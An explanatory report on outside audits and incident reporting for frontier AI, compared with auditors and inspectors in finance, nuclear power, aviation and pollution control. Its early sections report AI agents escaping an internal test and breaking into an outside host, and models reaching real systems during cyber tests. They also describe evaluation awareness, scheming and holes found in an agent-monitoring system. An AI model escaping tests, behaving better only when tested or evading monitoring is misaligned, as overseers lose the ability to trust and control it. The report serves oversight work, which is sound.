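# Independent audits and incident reporting for frontier AI models

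## What independent testing and incident reporting are meant to do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Laws often set the threshold at a certain amount of training computation. A small number of companies develop these models and also run most of the safety tests on them. Independent testing and auditing let outsiders do some of that work or check it. Incident reporting means that a developer tells a government or another outside body when something has gone wrong. Both respond to the problem that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does and also earn their money from them.

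Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's properties and risks, with each major release, but the cards are uneven. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that many cards don't explain how a test worked, and that some developers use outside testers without naming them.

The rest stays inside the company. This includes the test results it chose not to publish and the exact conditions behind those it did. It also includes the training records, which show what data went in, how much computation was used, and what the staff changed when the model misbehaved. The company also knows how its own employees use the model, which nobody can work out from the public product. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists questions an outsider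 would want answered about such use, for instance whether a model works for seconds or days without a person steering it, and what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

Security failures can go unnoticed by the organisations they affect. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems outside the test. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until someone told them. At least those two cases would probably not have come to light if Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet.

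Few outsiders do this kind of checking. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, cites both as examples of independent method. Transluce is an AI research nonprofit. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs an industry group of evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test frontier models, often before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of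 general-purpose models under the AI Act.

### The life of one model

Training a new model can take months. During that time, computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and staff save copies called checkpoints. An outsider with access at this stage could test several checkpoints to see when a worrying ability or habit first appears, and read the training data that might explain it.

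By spring some version is useful enough for the company to use internally, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects that the most advanced systems will always be used this way first, and Charnock and Moreno's paper quotes Anthropic's description of its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Employees may have the model write code, produce training data or test other models. The worry is that a model with bad aims, or one that an intruder has tampered with, could plant weaknesses in that code or spoil the training of its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts internal use, which the public doesn't see, with released products, where the public notices problems and companies often respond with fixes. An outsider could examine logs of what the model did, what permissions it had,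 and whether anyone was monitoring it.

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, once the developer has a near-final checkpoint and is running its last tests, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026). They have also had little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

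After release, anyone can test the model, but its safeguards hide what it could do without them, and users may send only a limited number of questions. The developer also keeps changing the model, for example by adding web search or letting customers retrain it for a special purpose. UK AISI proposes new tests after significant changes like these, and also when something developed by others, such as a new agent program, lets users get more out of the existing model. Brundage and colleagues found, however, that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders examine them again.

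Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint misses a lot. The worst harm may already have happened during internal use. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and a test of the model alone cannot reveal that. Some models can also tell a test from real use (known as evaluation awareness) and behave better in the test, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

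Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is one of the organisations that developers would invite in earlier, but the point about internal use hardly depends on trusting Apollo. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A test of a finished model cannot catch an incident that happens before the model is finished. Testing shortly before release still has one advantage, because a finding can delay the release. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems at that stage and that developers fixed them.

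### The limits of publication and of secrecy

Making developers publish everything would expose some ordinary trade secrets. A rival could use figures on how a company divides its computing power to work out that a new model was coming long before its release. Charnock and Moreno's paper identifies another, less obvious risk of disclosure, which is that news of one company shifting a large share of its computing to automated research might push others to do the same.

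Publishing other details would help attackers. A full account of how a safety filter works would also show people how to get around it, and developers already withhold their analyses of how someone might use a model to build biological or chemical weapons. The details that can be published often take an expert to interpret. A high score on a test of pathogen knowledge may mean that a model could help make a weapon, or only that it has learned a lot of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as an example of a question for an outside reviewer to resolve.

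When a company tests its own models, the people who judge whether a model is ready work for a company that wants to ship it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Without independent testing, customers and insurers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims. If a company does not disclose a failure, its competitors may well repeat it.

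Developers can fairly reply that they know their own systems better than any outside evaluator will, and Apollo Research concedes this about training runs in particular. The case for outside evaluators therefore rests on their different incentives and on specialist methods that developers have little commercial reason to build up. The incentives differ only in part, because evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

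### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation," "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect how much weight a result deserves. An evaluation is a test of what a model or safeguard does under stated conditions, though Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of companies. Verification is checking whether a particular claim is true. In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard.

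If a developer claims that its filter stops users from getting help with biological weapons, an evaluator writes a few hundred requests and counts how many get through. To verify the claim, someone checks that the figure in the system card matches the test records and that the test used the same filter customers face. An auditor would want both the test results and the verification, and would also ask what the company's own safety policy requires, who decided that the figure was good enough, whether that person could have delayed the release, and whether the filter also covers the copy of the model that employees use.

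An audit needs a meaningful standard to be useful. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor can confirm that claim, but nobody learns anything useful from it. Auditors therefore also need to measure companies against laws, industry practice or the companies' own detailed policies.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work differently, by what it does for the developer. An outsider may confirm the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing their design, investigate the same question with different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biosecurity. Only the first two test a developer's safety claims. An outside biologist who helps design an internal evaluation is doing useful work but not an independent check, so the phrase "external experts" in a system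 card does not by itself show that one took place.

All of this depends on evaluations, which are unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting in which it took place. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testing expands from a model to a system to many agents at once. An auditor who relies on a weak test can establish that the developer ran it honestly and still not know whether the model is safe. This is why there is interest in assurance levels, which are grades that state how far to trust an audit's conclusion and how much of it depends on the developer's word.

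### Access to a model and access to a company

The conclusions an outsider can draw depend on their access to the model and to the organisation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the three usual terms for access to a model from software testing. The last row below covers access to the organisation, which is separate.

| Access | What the outsider can reach | What becomes possible |
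|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Standard tests; hand-written attempts to get round safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the model's reasoning text or the probabilities behind its choice of words | Telling a refusal from an inability; attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with freedom to retrain the model | Stronger automated attacks; study of internal mechanisms; a search for dormant abilities |
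| Organisation | Documents, staff, logs | Checks on decisions, permissions, monitoring and training methods |

"Black-box" and "white-box" access have clear meanings, but "grey-box" is used inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues count reasoning text as grey-box access, while Charnock and Tlaie's paper allows it under black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a business that runs another company's model and holds its logs and instructions but none of its internals. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that an evaluator had grey-box access unless it lists what the evaluator saw.

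A developer can give outside evaluators white-box access without handing over the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", which lets evaluators run any analysis on the model through an interface but not copy it. The length of access also matters, because evaluators spend much of their time building tests and repairing ones that fail. A week with the weights may therefore be less useful than two months with the reasoning text.

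Even unlimited access to a model does not show an auditor most of what the company did with it. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for information about development and deployment, such as source code, training data and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues extend the list to board minutes, records of computing use, messages in which staff raised an alarm, and interviews with the people who run a process. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of such interviews, "They tell you what you're missing."

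In early 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Even skilled questioning of Claude from outside would be very unlikely to have found them. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months, try to get both kinds of access at once.

### Four flows of information

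The largest flow of information is from developer to auditor, usually under a private contract, and it creates risks for the developer. An evaluator who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards, and one who visits several companies may unintentionally pass know-how between them. Charnock and Tlaie's paper suggests remedies that other industries already use, including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and reading rooms on the company's premises. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. That is sensible for security, but it doesn't settle who decides what is necessary, and so far developers have mostly made that decision.

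Regulators receive less information, though the law can compel developers to provide it. Some reports are due at fixed intervals. California's SB 53, for example, requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Others are due after a reportable incident, an event that a law or agreement requires the developer to report (called a "critical safety incident" or a "serious incident" in statutes). Without such a duty, a regulator is poorly placed to investigate. *AI Forensics* describes the typical outside investigator, called in after the event, as having only black-box access, and deeper access depends on the cooperation of the company under investigation.

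Developers also share safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's reports combine its members' practices, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had each assessed the safety of the other's systems. But a warning about a new kind of failure is most useful to companies about to make the same mistake, and because those companies are competitors, a developer may be reluctant to warn them. An auditor with several clients can partly make up for this by noticing patterns that no single client could see.

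The last flow of information, from auditor to public, is the narrowest. An outside auditor can read sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, its scope and the reasoning behind it, while the board and perhaps a regulator get the full version. Many contracts could also give the developer a right to redact information before publication. Evaluators, in turn, withhold some information from developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of held-out test sets, which are questions that evaluators keep secret because a model trained on them would pass without having the ability or restraint the test is meant to measure.

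## Auditors and inspectors in finance, nuclear power and aviation, 1930s to 2020

Other industries have arranged audits and inspections for much longer than AI developers have. Listed companies hire their own auditors, while governments place examiners inside large banks. Nuclear operators answer to both a government inspector and a body they run themselves. Aircraft makers certify much of their own work on the government's behalf. The arrangements differ in who appoints the inspector, who pays and what the inspector may see, and inspectors under each have missed something serious.

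### Company auditors and the board that inspects them

After the stock market crash of 1929, the US Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. These laws require companies that sell shares to the public to publish accounts checked by an independent accountant. Congress considered giving the job to government auditors but left it to private firms. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, the head of New York's society of accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. For almost seventy years afterwards, companies chose and paid their auditors, and the profession wrote most of its own auditing rules.

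Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by more than $500 million over four years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had staff working permanently in Enron's offices and could see the ledgers and contracts. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld information about one partnership, but the firm already knew enough to be worried. In February 2001 its partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. In 2000 Andersen had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's transactions, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

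Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors, rather than managers, now hire the auditor, though the company still pays. The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

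The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects audit firms. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, and a levy on listed companies and brokers funds it. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

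The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) shows how an inspection works. The inspectors reviewed 64 of KPMG's audits. They picked 48 because they judged them risky and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics picked the other four. They read only parts of each audit, mostly the hardest parts. In eight of the 64 they found a "Part I.A deficiency", their main measure, which means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. A deficiency does not prove that the client's accounts were wrong. The inspectors often cannot tell, because they have the auditor's files and the company's public filings but no direct access to its books or managers. The public version identifies each company only by a letter. The PCAOB may publish criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months.

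The latest PCAOB results, published on 13 August 2026, look very good for the four largest firms. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives deficiency rates of 5% for Deloitte and for Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The combined Big Four rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Auditors of brokerages did far worse, with inspectors faulting 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

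The Big Four's results may have improved because the firms got better or because the inspectors became more lenient, and outsiders can't easily tell which. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) leans towards leniency. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. An audit firm can also secretly challenge a draft finding before the board and then appeal to the SEC. The article acknowledges that this explanation is speculation. It calculates that chance would produce a fall as large as the one from 2024 to 2025 only once in 14,000 times, but the PCAOB says that its selections are not representative and warns against comparing years. At KPMG, the numbers of risk-based and random selections did not change between the two years, so a change in that mix does not explain the drop there.

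Disciplinary cases also fell, from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties halved, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. Such a body would need protection from the government that appoints it and the firms it inspects.

### Examiners inside banks

A bank cannot choose its examiners or turn them away. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, permanently stations teams of its own employees at the largest ones, and the law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs. Banks fund the OCC through fees that depend mainly on their size. Their one way to put pressure on it has been to change their legal form, and with it their regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved in 2007 from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision,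 which depended on fees from the lenders it supervised. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office lost roughly $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate subcommittee investigated and published its findings in March 2013. JPMorgan had left information about the portfolio out of its reports to the OCC. In January 2012 it had also adopted a new risk model that cut the office's reported risk by about half while the traders were adding to their positions. The examiners received reports showing that the office had broken its risk limits but did not follow up on them. They had a legal right to the information, but they relied on the bank to tell them where the risk was and how to measure it.

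Examiners may also come to see things as the bank does. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers before the crisis. Staff told him that supervisors deferred too much to banks and that seeking consensus weakened their findings. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, later said that her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflicts of interest and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit, but she had secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues hesitated to challenge the bank.

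One safeguard is a 2004 law that makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have overseen. Congress passed it after the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank went to work for Riggs. AI evaluators who work inside a developer face the same temptation, perhaps a stronger one, because developers are also the main employers in the field.

### Nuclear power's two inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Each site normally has at least two of these inspectors, who are government employees and can go almost anywhere in the plant without an escort or advance notice. Plant owners pay for most of the NRC's work through fees they do not negotiate. The NRC limits each inspector to seven years at a site.

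Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still overlooked one of the worst near-accidents in the industry's history. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressurised water. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC staff had seen signs of the leak but had not understood their importance. The NRC's inspector general had already criticised the agency for letting the plant run past the date by which NRC staff wanted it inspected, partly out of concern for the cost to the owner. Better access would have changed little, because the inspectors did not understand what acid deposits on a reactor lid meant and their agency was reluctant to shut the plant.

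The nuclear industry also has its own inspectors. A presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the utilities to set and police their own standards, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US nuclear operator belongs to it and pays dues. About every two years, a team of some 20 people, including staff on loan from other plants, spends around two weeks at a site watching how people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the rating, but it tells the plant's management and the other chief executives, so a bad rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers. A bad rating also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

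Secrecy encourages plant staff to talk openly, but it also means the public cannot know when managers ignore a bad rating. Joseph Rees describes such a case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of INPO. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and senior executives left. Rees thinks INPO's influence depends heavily on the NRC's backing, and the Peach Bottom case supports his view.

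AI developers might copy the peer visits and the link to insurance more easily than the conditions that made them work. US utilities mostly had regional monopolies in those years, so engineers from one company could study another's weaknesses without helping their own take its customers. AI developers compete directly, but they share the fear behind Rees's title, that one company's accident could turn the public and the government against all of them.

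### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees act on its behalf. At first it appointed them individually. Under a 2005 rule, it began to authorise whole company units, whose members the company chose and managed. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing paid the unit's members, who as insiders could see far more than any outside auditor.

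The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Several official inquiries examined how the Boeing 737 MAX had won approval. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing had made MCAS, a flight-control system, much more powerful after early reviews. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not properly understood how the system changed during development.

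The House transportation committee finished its own investigation in September 2020. It found that in a 2012 Boeing simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay that could have destroyed a real aircraft. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the employees in this role who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who represents it, and managers may not interfere with their work.

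The 737 MAX shows the risk of letting AI companies test their own models on the grounds that they know the models best. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and some knew about the danger, but their careers depended on Boeing and the regulator did not hear from them. The history of MCAS also shows why an early test of an AI checkpoint should not count as approval of the final model.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

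Enron and the 737 MAX suggest that people find it hard to report against whoever pays them. A few disasters cannot prove this, because nobody knows how the same inspectors would have behaved if someone else had paid them. Duflo and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor makes three visits, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimneys, and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator take away the licence of any auditor who cheated. But the typical plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that, done properly, would have cost a textile plant around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently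 not taking all the measurements.

The sample covered all 473 plants that had to have a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Starting in 2009, the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
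- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a "back-check" but not where or when it would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers compared each auditor's readings with the back-checks, scaling each gap by how much that pollutant normally varied, and averaged the results for water and air. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

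The researchers also sent the colleges, unannounced, to plants under the old system, which still hired their own auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in the narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found 19%. The auditors had apparently invented readings that were within the limit but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

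Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants they were randomly assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, with auditors under the new system placing 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

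Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because plants cleaned up where honest reports were likely to bring a heavy penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% when it exceeded the limit by less than half.

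The trial tested the four changes as one package, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Readings jumped closer to the true values when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but that comparison was not randomised. The trial also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Under either system, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, and better auditing does not affect plants that avoid it. The state found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment of auditors across Gujarat in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price.

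### What frontier AI lacks

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. The usual defence of this arrangement is that auditors must protect their reputations, because an auditor whom nobody believes has nothing to sell. The economists found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more, even in Gujarat. But a plant that wants a clean report will pay for a reputation for leniency, and Andersen had one of the best reputations in accounting. The trial is much better evidence than either of these points, and it suggests that AI developers should not choose their auditors or set the price.

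Random assignment is harder when auditors need rare skills. In 2011, Italy stopped letting mayors appoint their towns' auditors and began drawing them at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that town finances improved, and more so where the auditors had more expertise. An expert in biological weapons would be of limited use in auditing a model's hacking abilities, and few organisations can do either job well. A developer would also have to teach each new auditor its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of several years where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. An AI scheme could do the same with a small pool of evaluators, as long as someone other than the developer assigned them.

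Back-checks depended on measurements that a second team could repeat with the same equipment. Some claims about AI can be checked this way, such as whether a published score matches the test records. Claims about whether a model is dangerous are much harder to back-check, because two honest teams may get different results if one is better at drawing out the model's abilities, and a model that recognises a test may mislead both. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second team would then reward them for missing the same problems.

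Agreed standards were just as important. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and PCAOB inspectors can call an audit deficient because written rules specify what evidence it needed. Bank examiners at JPMorgan had less to judge against, because the bank defined the risk with its own model. AI auditors are often in the same position, because developers write many of the policies and tests that outsiders use to judge them. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to measure safety by, so nuclear inspectors look at maintenance, training and whether staff follow procedures. An AI auditor can examine similar things without knowing exactly how dangerous a model is, though nobody has yet shown which company practices predict safer models.

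The older systems also work slowly. INPO returns to a plant about every two years, and the PCAOB's August 2026 reports mostly concern accounts for 2024. Reactors and accounting methods change little in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions change. Yearly reviews could still cover matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. Retesting the model after each major change, as UK AISI proposes, requires either evaluators who stay close to the company or extensive automated checking.

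Faster and more honest reports would still help only if someone acted on them. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution where they expected punishment, and Peach Bottom's owner changed its management only after the NRC shut the plant down.

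## How aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity report incidents, 1976 to 2026

Inspectors visit an organisation for a few weeks or check a sample of its work, so they usually learn about other problems only if someone reports them. In aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them. After a crash, investigators who neither regulate airlines nor award damages collect the evidence themselves. Nuclear plants must telephone their regulator within hours of certain incidents. Cybersecurity has borrowed from each of these systems, with mixed success.

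### Confessing to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

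The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no such powers, to collect the reports. NASA also wanted the data for its research on human error, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA helps pay for it, and NASA does not let its analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

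Suppose a pilot flies the wrong way round a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting to land. She reports the mistake on a form, online or on paper. The top of the form, called the identification strip, has her name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the report is then handled.

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If they see an urgent hazard, they can send out a warning at once, without names.
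2. They combine it with any other reports of the same event and decide whether it needs full analysis. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up details.
3. NASA removes everything that could identify her or anyone else, and returns the strip to her with a date stamp. It keeps no copy.
4. Reports that receive full analysis go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

ASRS sends its warnings to whoever can fix the problem, but it cannot order a correction itself. In 2023 it warned that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and promised corrected charts by October.

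The pilot keeps the strip because the FAA can still open a case and find that she broke a rule if it learns of her mistake from another source, such as radar. However, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the competence to fly.
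- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The FAA also may not use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who filed it. None of this protects someone who reports a crime or an accident, because NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still on them.

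NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now often receives more than 10,000 a month. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA acknowledges nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Still, people have kept using it for fifty years, and the FAA says NASA has never breached reporters' confidentiality.

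### Nuclear power's one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines

Confidential reports are of little use when a government may have to evacuate a town. The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. The plant first called the NRC's regional office around three hours later and reached an answering service. In February 1980 the NRC began requiring plants to report 12 types of serious event within an hour. It later sorted events by urgency. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the deadlines in force in July 2026.

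| Deadline | Examples of what must be reported |
|---|---|
| One hour | The plant declares an emergency; operators depart from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public |
| Four hours | The plant's operating limits require a shutdown; emergency cooling water enters the reactor system; the plant plans a press release about a safety matter |
| Eight hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have prevented a safe shutdown; a contaminated person goes to hospital |

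According to the NRC, these reports let the agency act quickly if it must and respond to public concern. The second purpose helps explain why a press release can trigger a report.

The first call can be short and incomplete because the plant's operator must keep adding to it. While an event continues, the operator must immediately report any worsening of conditions, the findings of its own assessments, and any plant behaviour it does not understand. For many events, it also submits a written analysis within 60 days. The NRC publishes the initial notifications and names the plant. The operator can retract a notification if further analysis shows that the event did not meet the reporting threshold.

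The industry considers some of these calls a waste of time. Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021) describes a 2018 petition from its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, to abolish all immediate reports of nonemergency events. The NRC agreed only in part. Its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* proposed dropping six requirements for events that the agency said were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action or were ones it would learn about in another way. The estimated net saving for the agency and the whole industry combined was only about $3.7 million in present value, so cost is a weak argument for cutting the reports. A better argument would be that irrelevant reports take up the attention of the people who must respond. The NRC has since proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules, as gHale reported in *Nuclear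 Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

### Cyberattacks and the 72-hour clock

Until recently, most American companies had no general duty to tell the federal government about a cyberattack. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It contacted the FBI, which brought in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the agency responsible for helping other companies defend themselves. CISA's acting director told senators he didn't think Colonial would have contacted his agency if the FBI hadn't brought it in.

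The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, requires an organisation in a sector such as energy, health or finance to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. The organisation must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It must then update the report when it learns something important, as a nuclear plant must.

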